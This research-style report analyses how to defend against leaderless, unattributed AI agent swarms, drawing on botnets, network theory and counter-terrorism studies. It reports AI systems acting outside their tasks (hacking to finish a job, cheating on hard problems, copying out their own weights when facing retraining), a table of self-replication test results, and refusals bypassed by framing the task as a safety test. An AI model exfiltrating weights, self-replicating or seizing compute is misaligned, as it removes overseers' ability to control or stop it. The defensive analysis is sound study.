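# Defending against decentralised, unattributed threats from advanced AI systems

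## The kinds of threat and the terms needed to describe them

A decentralised threat is a source of harm that survives the loss of any one of its parts. A threat is unattributed when the defender is not confident enough about who is responsible to act. Ordinary defence relies on the threat having an essential part and a known source. An army plans its strikes around the enemy's headquarters, and a government can deter an attack only if it knows whom to threaten with retaliation. A threat from advanced AI systems may have no essential part and no known source, because one AI program can run as many copies at once and can act over the internet through accounts that do not reveal who started it.

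IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He said that within six to twelve months a large group of cooperating AI programs might be able to seize and hold computers across the whole internet, with losses that could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. How seriously to take this warning depends on two separate questions. The first is whether a threat without a centre or a known author is really harder to defeat than a visible adversary. The second is whether current or near-future AI systems fit that description. Defenders also need to know how to judge the risk beforehand, notice an attack, trace it, choose a response while the source is still in doubt, and shut the system down.

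### Centre and author

If a threat has a centre, such as a command post or a server, the defender can strike it or switch it off. The defender can also deter, bargain with, prosecute or contact the threat's author, if the author is known. A threat can have a centre without a known author, or the reverse.

Botnets show the difference. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has hijacked with malicious software to carry out a common program. In the simplest design, one server sends commands to all of them. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass commands to one another without a central server. The table gives a familiar example of each combination.

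| | Author known | Author unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a centre** | An invading army | Covert sabotage by a state that hides its part in it |
| **Has no centre** | A peer-to-peer botnet whose makers the police have identified | A self-spreading program of unknown origin |

The combinations call for different defences. In covert sabotage, a defender who finds the channel carrying the orders can cut it without learning who gave them. The machines infected by the peer-to-peer botnet will keep exchanging instructions even if a court jails its makers.

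Conficker, a program that began to spread among Windows computers in 2008, became a threat with no centre and no known author. Infected machines at first looked for orders at internet addresses that the program generated, and from February 2009 defenders stopped the public from registering those addresses. Conficker's authors got past the block at a few addresses, which was enough to move many machines to a new version with a peer-to-peer network. SRI International, a research institute that analysed the program, noted at the time that defenders had no equivalent way to hinder deliveries through that network. Defenders also could not find out who wrote the program. The Conficker Working Group, the alliance of companies and researchers that fought it, counted this among its key failures, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. In eWeek's *Conficker*,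 an expert explains that an ordinary intrusion leaves a fairly direct connection between attacker and victim, whereas the author of a self-spreading program may release it and never communicate with it again. Any further commands arrive from other victims' machines, in several countries, and the evidence on those machines may be gone by the time a court order is granted.

Whether a threat is "unknown" also depends on whose knowledge is meant. Bekker (2019) relays a report by the journalist Mark Bowden, who had obtained a December 2015 article from a classified American journal that explained why Conficker's makers abandoned it. Governments may know more about a threat than the public does, but they may still find it hard to act openly on that knowledge if they cannot show their evidence.

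Attribution means establishing who or what is behind an act. When AI is involved, this includes identifying the machine the act came from, the AI model that produced it, the operator who ran the model, and the party responsible. A defender may know only some of these. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for identifying AI programs that work across organisations, therefore requires every action to be traceable to both an identity and the model that produced it, since an attacker could replace the model without changing the identity. Attribution can also be difficult when every identity is valid. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats an owner who disclaims what an AI program did, and an adversary who runs many individually valid identities, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. Such an attack can make a threat from a single source appear decentralised.

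A disruption may also have no attacker behind it. When disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on an unnamed contact's belief that a superintelligent AI could be responsible. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the events were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, the explanations that emerged were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

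### Models, weights, agents and swarms

An AI model is a computer program that, in most cases today, has learned its task from data. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside the model's network. Weights matter to defenders because they are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The hardware, together with the software and data centres around it, is called compute.

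The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret and sells access over the internet, so it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights is irreversible, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) points out, and it lets users remove safeguards fairly easily. According to the paper, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today may therefore appear within a year in an open-weight model that no one can withdraw.

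An AI agent is a model set up to use software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction. It can create files, act on websites and hand tasks to other agents. A swarm is a group of agents that divide work and share information, with or without a leader. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* gives the harmless example of hospital agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. It also reports AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger's comparison of a swarm to a bee colony, whose members work for the hive without waiting for the queen's direction.

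Writers on propaganda use "swarm" more narrowly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across several platforms. This stricter definition helps distinguish swarms from other uses of AI. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that a flood of AI-written political posts need not come from a swarm, and that people who use AI to manage many accounts do not necessarily form one. It finds that the components of swarms are already emerging, but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are widely used for propaganda.

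A large number of agents is not necessarily a swarm either. In 2026 a volunteer group named Swarmchasers found a fleet of agents on a cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. All of them were apparently trying to establish which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, and some probed protected computer systems along the way. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* notes that the researchers saw no evidence of real-time coordination among the agents, so they were not a swarm under the definition above, even though they shared a task.

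A botnet is a set of captured machines, while a swarm is a set of agents, which can change their approach when something blocks them. The two can combine, and Amodei warns of a swarm that builds a botnet and runs on it.

### Four respects in which an AI system can lack a centre

A system can be spread over many places and still be under central control. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call the training of a model "distributed" when one body coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the compute and no body coordinates it. By their account, xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at many sites, but its training was not decentralised because one company ran it. INTELLECT-1, a smaller model, was trained by many contributors in many places.

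The same distinction applies once a model is running. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too. An AI system can meet or fail to meet this condition in four separate respects.

Storage is the simplest case. A developer can guard or delete a model's weights if the only copy is on its own servers. Once thousands of people have downloaded the file, or a thief has copied it, deleting one copy leaves the others. But a stored copy does nothing until someone or something runs it.

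Where a system runs also matters. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities at large scale, because running it at that scale takes specialised compute that sits mostly in centralised clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. Defenders can intervene at those clusters. The argument does not extend to small deployments. According to *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill, Anthropic researchers split a model of 26 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one fragment of a word every two and a half seconds. That is far too slow for most purposes, but it shows that a capable model can run outside a data centre.

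It is harder to tell from outside who is in command. A person may direct every agent, one agent may direct the others, or the agents may divide the work among themselves. Mixed forms are likely. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes agents that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node, which makes them hard to classify as either centrally commanded or a hive. An apparently leaderless network may also have a less visible centre. Kryś and colleagues identify two such centres in model training, a single server through which all copies of the model synchronise and an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. As of July 2025 they knew of no training project that had fully dispensed with both. At the other extreme, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) mentions semi-autonomous agents that operate across several platforms with no single body overseeing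 them all.

Finally, threats differ in whether the agents involved share a goal. Copies of one model with the same instructions can pursue the same goal without a commander. This makes them resilient but also predictable, because a defender who understands one copy has learned something about the rest. Agents that belong to different owners may do harm together without a common goal, leaving a defender with no plan to uncover or enemy to defeat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites a finding from systems engineering that harm can arise from the interaction of components even when each one works as its designers intended.

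These respects vary independently, and a defender needs only one point on which the threat still depends. A swarm with no leader may still run entirely on one company's servers, in which case the company can shut it down. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 divided the work among themselves, but they used models that OpenAI was running in its own evaluations. A company can stop such a swarm only if it notices that its own system is the source and acts before the agents set up working copies elsewhere (self-replication).

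### Rogue AI, containment and neutralisation

The press now applies the word "rogue" to a wide range of behaviour. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found the Tencent fleet, uses it roughly for an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task, as Mint reports. In her example, a user asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to supply the login details, and the agent hacks the bank. A stricter definition is more useful for defence, in which a rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer, its operator and everyone else. The Tencent agents overstepped their task, but Tencent traced the activity to evaluations of other companies' models on its own platform, so someone could have stopped them.

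Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of activity that the looser usage mixes up. AI systems have already broken into computers they had no permission to enter, and they have broken out of the environments meant to hold them. Sourbut treats full escape and infiltration from the inside as still hypothetical, though he thinks both may be close. Only full escape clearly meets the stricter definition. A dangerous AI system need not be rogue, since a criminal group can operate one and keep it under control.

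Once a harmful system is active, a defender has two separate jobs. Containment stops the system from spreading or doing further harm, perhaps while it is still running. Neutralisation removes it, so that it does not return when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete puts the defender back roughly where the incident began. He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. That case is speculative, but Conficker is a simpler, real example. The working group kept the author from taking control of the botnet but could not clean the infected computers, so the threat was contained but not neutralised.

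Defence depends on several parties that control different things. AI developers hold the weights of closed models, see how customers use them and can withdraw access. Cloud operators can stop the machines on which a system runs, and network operators can cut the connections between them. Owners of infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals decide how exposed their systems are and whether they can keep working when disconnected. Governments have intelligence services, legal powers to compel action and channels to other governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are safe, and also names the companies that deploy agents and the open-source communities that maintain much of the software. How much each party can contribute depends on which part of the system is still centralised and who controls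 it. If a closed model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer may be able to stop it alone. The developer cannot shut down an open-weight model running on hijacked household devices, so the task falls to network operators and the devices' owners, most of whom will not know that their devices have been hijacked.

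## Whether a threat without a leader or a known author is harder to defeat

### What the defender loses

A single strike cannot end a threat that has no centre, and if its author is unknown, the defender has nobody to deter or bargain with. A defender who acts on suspicion risks punishing the wrong party.

Bargaining can fail when an adversary has no leader, even if everyone knows who the adversary is. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) describes this happening in Quebec in October 1970. The Quebec Liberation Front was a loose set of separatist cells made up of friends and relatives. One cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, which apparently knew little of the first cell's plan, kidnapped Pierre Laporte, the province's labour minister. The first cell then offered to free both men in return for two concessions, but the second insisted that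 every demand be met. Neither cell could make a deal that bound the other, so the government had no one to settle with, and Laporte died during the crisis.

A defender also gets warning from known opponents by watching them. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, police closely monitored militant cells in Montreal, London and Milan before exposing them, and kept some British plotters under surveillance for months or even years. Such surveillance starts from a name, an address or a phone number. A defender facing an AI system that nobody has claimed has none of these at first, and may not learn of the preparations until the attack.

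The psychologist Daniel Gilbert gives a reason to think people will also prepare less for such a threat. In a 2006 Los Angeles Times essay on why global warming alarmed people less than terrorism did, he argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, imminent and sudden. He thought global warming had none of these features. To show that intention matters, he noted that people worried more about anthrax, which killed almost no one in a typical year, than about influenza, which killed between 250,000 and 500,000.

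This evidence is weak. Gilbert cites no experiments, and the two diseases differ in more than intention. A future anthrax attack could kill far more people than past ones did, so worrying more about anthrax is not obviously a mistake. His argument also fits AI less well than it fits the climate. A large cyberattack would be sudden and immediate, and people readily imagine an agent behind a technical failure, as the US Homeland Security Secretary's contact did when disruptions hit Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Gilbert's argument applies better to the period before an attack, when copies of an AI system may be accumulating on other people's machines but nobody has been harmed yet.

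### How much of a network a defender must remove

Physicists have worked out what share of a network's nodes someone must remove before the rest breaks up into small, isolated pieces. Here, the nodes are machines or people, joined by the channels between them.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the answer for nodes that drop out at random. Imagine following a link from one node to the next. If the network is to hold together, the node at the far end must on average have at least one further link that leads onward. The nodes one reaches in this way are not typical, because a node with twenty links lies at the end of ten times as many links as a node with two. Their average number of links, written κ, is therefore higher than the plain average:

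κ = (mean of the squared number of links per node) ÷ (mean number of links per node)

One of those κ links is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If someone removes a random share p of all nodes, each onward link still leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − p. The network falls apart when, on average, fewer than one onward link survives, that is, when (κ − 1)(1 − p) drops below 1. The critical share is therefore:

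p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

If chance alone decides which nodes in a network are linked, the variance of the number of links per node equals the mean. With an average of 10 links, the mean of the squares is therefore 10² + 10 = 110, which gives κ = 110/10 = 11 and p = 1 − 1/(11 − 1), or 90 per cent. A defender who disabled the machines in such a network of 10,000 in whatever order they were found would have to disable about 9,000 before the rest lost contact with one another. *Network resilience* (2020) gives the formula for random networks in a simpler form, 1 minus 1 over the mean number of links. The threshold is thus already 75 per cent at four links per node, and going from 10 links to 20 raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent.

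In many real networks, most nodes have one or two links, while a few, called hubs, have a great many. Hubs raise κ sharply because it depends on the square of each node's number of links, and this makes the network even harder to break up by removing nodes at random. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the physical network of the Internet would stay connected until random failures had removed more than 99 per cent of its nodes.

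A defender who can find the hubs, or best-connected nodes, faces a much easier task. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) reports what happens when the hubs are deleted first. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes fell into fragments after losing about 3 per cent of its nodes, and a sample of the web with 325,729 pages broke up after losing 6.7 per cent. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* repeats these figures and describes the same pattern in food webs, which withstand the random loss of about 95 per cent of their species but collapse when about 20 per cent disappear, starting with the most connected. Another figure in the 2000 paper is hard to reconcile with the formula. A simulated random network with four links per node fell apart at 28 per cent, whereas the formula gives 75 per cent. The results for the Internet and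 the web do not depend on that figure.

For a network with hubs, a map can therefore help the defender more than the ability to reach many machines. An attacker who knows this can build a network without hubs, but messages would then need more steps to cross it. In Albert and colleagues' simulations, a random network had longer paths between nodes than a hub-based network with the same number of links.

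These thresholds mark the point at which a network becomes disconnected, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. A thousand AI agents that each commit fraud independently do as much damage after losing contact with one another as before, while a group that has to act together may fail long before it loses 90 per cent of its members. The formula also describes a fixed network, whereas a self-replicating system replaces its losses. It assumes too that nodes drop out independently, which may not be true of identical AI copies.

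### The record on removing leaders

Whether the lack of a leader makes a threat harder to defeat depends partly on how well removing the leader works against threats that have one. If it seldom helps, defenders lose little when there is no leader to remove. Three studies of militant groups tried to measure how much it helps and reached different conclusions.

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, collected 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which one of 96 organisations lost a leader to arrest or killing. *No Martyr Left Behind* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2010) summarises her 2009 article, which found that the result depended heavily on the group's size, age and type. Groups with fewer than 25 members collapsed 54 per cent of the time after losing a leader, and groups with more than 10,000 members only 9 per cent. Nearly a third of groups less than ten years old dissolved, but none that had lasted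 forty years or more did. Religious groups collapsed in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and ideological ones in about a third. The collapse rate was higher, at 70 per cent, among organisations that had not lost a leader in this way. Jordan concluded that the tactic was ineffective and could make groups more dangerous.

Bryan Price reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012). He studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008, including 204 cases in which a group's top leader was captured or killed. According to Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, Price found that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that had not, after controlling for other factors. About 30 per cent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

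A government tends to catch leaders at turning points in a war, when the government may already be winning or losing, so an outcome that follows the capture may have had another cause. To try to get round this problem, Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful attempts to capture or kill leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which succeed. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and suffered only a mild illness. In 1996 a late change of itinerary kept the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev out of a car in which Russian agents had hidden explosives.

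Johnston found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 46 of them successful, in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, given that a campaign in his data had only about a 9 per cent chance of ending in any given year. He found no clear sign that failed attempts made matters worse. He considers removing leaders useful but warns against relying on it alone.

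The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Johnston objects that earlier researchers treated the removal of a leader as a failure unless the group quickly collapsed, which hides any partial weakening. Jordan replies to Price that a group that ends ten years after losing its leader may have ended for another reason. She also notes that Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not attack civilians, and that he counted only top leaders, which may make removing leaders look more effective.

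Johnston's comparison handles the problem of timing best, because governments had chosen to strike in both sets of cases. Jordan's 70 per cent figure is the weakest evidence, because groups that never lose a leader to the state may be too feeble to attract the effort, and feeble groups collapse anyway. The findings agree more on which groups are vulnerable. Jordan and Price both found that removal had little effect on groups more than twenty years old. Johnston's results suggested the opposite about age, but he divided younger from older groups at ten years.

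None of this settles what happens when a group has little hierarchy to begin with. Johnston says there is little empirical evidence that decentralised groups withstand the state better, and suggests that scattered cells may find it too hard or too dangerous to organise large attacks. Jordan answers that in her case studies, groups that were already decentralised coped better with losing a leader. She thinks a group that scatters because it has lost its leader is different and may well be weaker.

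Some resilient groups owe their survival to organisation. A 2023 NDU Press review of Jordan's later book notes that Hamas's leadership survived 81 attempts to remove its members, and mentions the group's well-structured bureaucracy, social services and community support. A group like this can survive the loss of a leader because it has an office and a procedure for replacing him. A defender faces much the same practical difficulty as with a leaderless network, but still has an organisation to bargain with.

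### Netwar and its critics

In their 2001 book *Networks and Netwars*, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt used the word "netwar" for conflicts in which at least one side organises as a network instead of a hierarchy. Writers in this tradition argue that networks have several advantages over states. Members share information directly instead of sending it through a congested headquarters. The network grows by adding links, and local groups can try new methods without asking permission. Because cells depend little on each other, the police cannot use one captured cell to break up the rest. Some conclude that those fighting a network must organise as a network too.

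Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones reply that a secret network cannot have all these advantages at once. If cells know little about each other, the police learn little from capturing one, but it is also harder for the cells to learn from each other's mistakes. A network that expands by admitting strangers risks admitting informers. When members disagree about aims or tactics, no one has the authority to settle the dispute.

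They support this with many cases. A Montreal drug-smuggling network lost shipment after shipment during two years of police surveillance, and its members did not work out why. They blamed one another, and those whose shipments had failed took wilder risks to restore their reputations. German anarchists in the 1880s knew that the police were intercepting the couriers who smuggled their banned newspaper. One of them proposed giving the job to a small, trusted commission in London, but rival leaders objected, nobody could overrule them, and the arrests continued. The Egyptian militants who assassinated President Anwar al-Sadat in 1981 were a coalition of independent groups, some of whose leaders learned of the plot only hours beforehand. Within days, the state crushed the uprising that followed.

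Al-Qaida is their main modern example. Its central leadership closely managed the September 11 attacks and the 1998 bombings of American embassies. After it lost its base in Afghanistan, local cells acted more on their own, and by 2008 it had shown little ability to mount complex operations. A local group did carry out a devastating attack on trains in Madrid in 2004, but three of its thirteen bombs failed to explode, and information from one of them led to arrests within days.

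Such cases are limited evidence. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks, which they considered the least favourable to their thesis, but they did not calculate how often networks fail compared with hierarchies of similar size and strength. Historians also know most about the networks that the police penetrated.

Hierarchical groups could do more than leaderless ones, but a single arrest could do them more damage. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones cite Peru's Shining Path as an example of the cohesion that a strong leader can provide, while Johnston cites it as an example of collapse, because the capture of its leader, Abimael Guzmán, crippled its bid for power in 1992. Italy's Red Brigades tightened their hierarchy because loosely run groups were so easy to infiltrate, but the authorities later used intelligence from captured leaders to dismantle what remained of the organisation.

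"Harder to defeat" therefore conflates how hard a network is to eliminate with how capable it is of attack. A leaderless human network tends to be harder to eliminate than one with leaders, but less capable of the large, coordinated attacks that defenders fear most. The difficult case for a defender would be a network that was as hard to eliminate as a leaderless group but could coordinate attacks as well as a group with leaders.

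### Whether copies of an AI model escape these weaknesses

Many of the weaknesses that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe arise because a network's members are people who have to trust one another. In one sample of Red Brigades recruits, 70 per cent already had a friend in the organisation. In a sample of Islamist fighters, at least 75 per cent had earlier ties of family or friendship. Such ties take years to form, which limits how fast a human network can grow. Copying an AI model requires no such ties. Compute limits how many copies can run, but each new copy has the same skills as the last, so the network does not need to train new members. Copies that share an aim may sometimes coordinate without exchanging any messages, because each can roughly predict what another will do by working out what it would do in the same position.

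Copies that start out identical still diverge as they take in different information. One copy can share what it discovers only by sending a message or writing to a shared store, and a defender may intercept either. The copies therefore have to choose between sharing lessons and staying hidden, as human networks did. Identical reasoning can also waste effort. If a thousand copies each look for the most promising target, they may all settle on the same one unless a random draw, a list or a coordinator divides the work.

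Copies also need a way to recognise each other. When a model's weights are public, a defender can run the model too and introduce copies that behave like the others while reporting on them. Secret keys would help keep these infiltrators out, but a defender who captures a machine may find the key on it.

The most serious disadvantage of identical copies is that they share their flaws. Suppose a countermeasure, such as an input that makes the model stop working, has a 90 per cent chance of stopping any one system. Against 100 unrelated systems, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and on average ten would survive. Against 100 copies with the same flaw, there is a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of them and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none. Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they run with different surrounding software and process different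 information. The network formula can still overstate a swarm's resilience, because a defender who would have to remove 90 per cent of the machines at random might be able to disable all of them through one shared flaw.

Shared behaviour also helps the defender because anyone with the same model can study it in a laboratory to learn how it reacts when blocked and which patterns of behaviour identify it. The developer of a closed model is in a good position to do this. It would be much harder if a thief had retrained a stolen model and kept the new version private, since the defender would then have only a related model to study.

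An operator could reduce the risk from shared flaws by mixing models from several developers. Those models would differ in their abilities, and perhaps in how they interpreted the same instructions, so the swarm would have some of the coordination problems of human networks. The models might also still rely on the same software to pass messages, and a fault in that software would affect all of them.

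These arguments are based on how AI models work, and we cannot test them against the history of militant groups because none of those groups had interchangeable members. The arguments give good reason to expect that AI copies would not face the limits on recruitment and training that human groups do. There is much less reason to think that copies could share what they learn without exposing themselves.

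### When each property makes defence harder

The lack of a centre matters most when each part can do harm and obtain what it needs without the others, as in large-scale fraud, where each agent can pick its own victims. It matters less in an attack that must hit several power stations at the same moment. The agents have to agree on the time, so a defender who disrupts their communication may prevent the attack even if most of them keep running. The rate of replacement also matters, because even a slow, clumsy network will outlast a defender who removes its parts more slowly than it adds new ones.

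A network without a leader may still depend on a shared source of supplies. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article by a counter-terrorism researcher, concludes that dismantling supply lines, attacking logistics and cutting off outside support is generally more effective than concentrating on leaders. The equivalent supplies for an AI system are compute, online accounts and money, so a leaderless swarm is still vulnerable if it gets any of these from a single supplier.

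Not knowing the author harms the defender most when the author can still direct the attack or is likely to launch another. Identifying the author then gives the defender someone to arrest, deter or bargain with, and some idea of what the attacker wants. Identification matters less once the author has lost contact with a self-spreading program, since an arrest might prevent another attack but would not clean the infected machines. It also does not help much if the author is in a country that will not hand over suspects, or has nothing that the defender can threaten.

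Some defences work the same way whoever is responsible. A defender can repair the flaw through which an attacker gets in, or disconnect a hospital's equipment from the Internet, without knowing who the attacker is. If no person is directing the system any longer, identifying the AI model may be most useful, because the defender can then look for flaws that its copies share.

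## Judging whether an AI system could run without a centre

Whether an AI system could run without a centre depends largely on its supplies. It needs model weights, suitable chips and money to pay its bills, and it needs more than one source of each to survive the loss of any one supplier.

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An assessor can break those two abilities into six conditions and check whether a given system meets each one.

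| Condition | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Obtain the weights, or paid access to a model | The developer holds the only copies and can recognise and close the system's accounts |
| Obtain compute | Suitable machines exist only where an operator would notice the system and stop it |
| Pay for the compute | The bills exceed what the system can earn, steal or receive from a backer |
| Keep running | A restart, an unpaid bill or a routine security check ends a copy for good |
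| Copy itself | The average copy starts fewer than one working successor before someone stops it |
| Coordinate the copies | The harm requires cooperation, and defenders can cut every channel the copies use |

A person can supply whatever the AI system lacks. For example, a criminal who rents servers for it provides both the compute and the money, and the system may then run without a centre even though it could not have set itself up. Assessors therefore have to state how much human help they assume.

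Air and colleagues trace how AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules since METR wrote. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. Over much of the same period, models became far better at the tasks involved in self-replication.

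### Getting hold of a model

The first condition already holds for open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from a general index of test scores, and the eight-month figure is an upper bound based on METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Some malicious users have already switched to open models after running into the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude, according to the company's head of threat intelligence (Sabin, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026).

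A closed model can spread only if someone steals its weights or the model copies them out itself. Models have tried to copy out their weights in experiments designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests.

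A model could seek more compute without any drive to survive. In 2026 METR reported on the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, meaning copies of a model that run there without permission. Robert Wiblin, in a podcast episode about the report, traces the motive to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. He concludes from the report that current models readily cheat on very hard problems. Seizing extra compute could be another way to finish the task.

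### Hardware and its price

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. The memory required is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One of the models Air and colleagues tested, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B, has 122 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 119 GB, and it ran on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

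A model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 1,050 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H100s has only 8 × 80 = 640 GB, so the operator would have to connect two servers. Or the operator could round each parameter to half a byte, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality. The weights would then take up 525 GB and fit on one server, leaving 115 GB for the model's working memory.

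Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for a pair of H100s, or $2.50 to $4 per chip. At that rate, one eight-chip server costs:

8 chips × $2.50 to $4 × 24 hours = $480 to $768 a day

The version that needs two servers would cost $960 to $1,536 a day. These figures are scaled up from the price of a pair of chips, and providers may charge a different rate for eight closely connected chips. At the low end, Air and colleagues ran a capable model of 27 billion parameters on a single older chip, an A100, which rents for $24 to $48 a day.

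Cost alone would therefore not prevent one copy, or ten, from running. A thousand of the eight-chip servers would cost $480,000 to $768,000 a day, which only a state or a very successful criminal operation could keep paying. There can be many more agents than servers, because one server can run many agents from a single loaded copy of the weights. Sharing servers makes a moderate swarm cheap, but it also gives defenders fewer machines to find.

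A system without a human backer would have to pay its own expenses. AISI's tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. In simplified versions of such tasks, the best models did better at obtaining money and compute than at the later stages of replication. AISI also classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published interfaces increasingly let agents carry out transactions such as transferring assets. Developers built these tools for legitimate users, but an agent that can move money relies less on a person to pay for its servers. The system could not keep paying its own expenses if banks, exchanges and cloud companies found and froze its accounts before it could open others.

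Renting from several companies at once could hide the total amount of computing power being rented. Kryś and colleagues describe a similar trick, which they call compute structuring, in which a developer divides one large training job among several cloud providers to avoid a legal threshold. Each provider sees only a modest customer, and they expect this to be hard to detect unless providers share information. Running copies of a finished model would be easier to divide than training, because the servers do not have to keep synchronising their weights.

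Hijacking hardware avoids the rent but narrows the choice of machines. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. Household devices are plentiful but slow. At 0.39 tokens per second, the speed in the television-box experiment, an agent would need about 21 minutes to write 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs. A swarm could use such devices to store files or pass on messages, but it would need better machines to plan and carry out an attack.

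### What the self-replication tests found

AISI measures the skills involved with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of them. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent on those 11. They were weakest at installing a copy on new compute and keeping access to it. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

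Success on separate tasks can overstate how well a model could complete them in sequence. A system with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴). It could try again after a failure if the failure had not alerted anyone. The tests may also understate what models can do. AISI acknowledges that it does not always build the best supporting software for a model. It found no sign that models were failing on purpose in more than 2,700 records of past tests, although its methods could have missed this.

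In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. They instructed an agent to break into a server, find login details there, copy a model and its supporting software across, and start the copy. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

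| Model running the agent | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The gap between the two columns comes from models that refused the task. Refusals are a weak barrier for open models, because users can train them away, and Air and colleagues often got past them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. The improvement within each company's models is more striking, with Claude going from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

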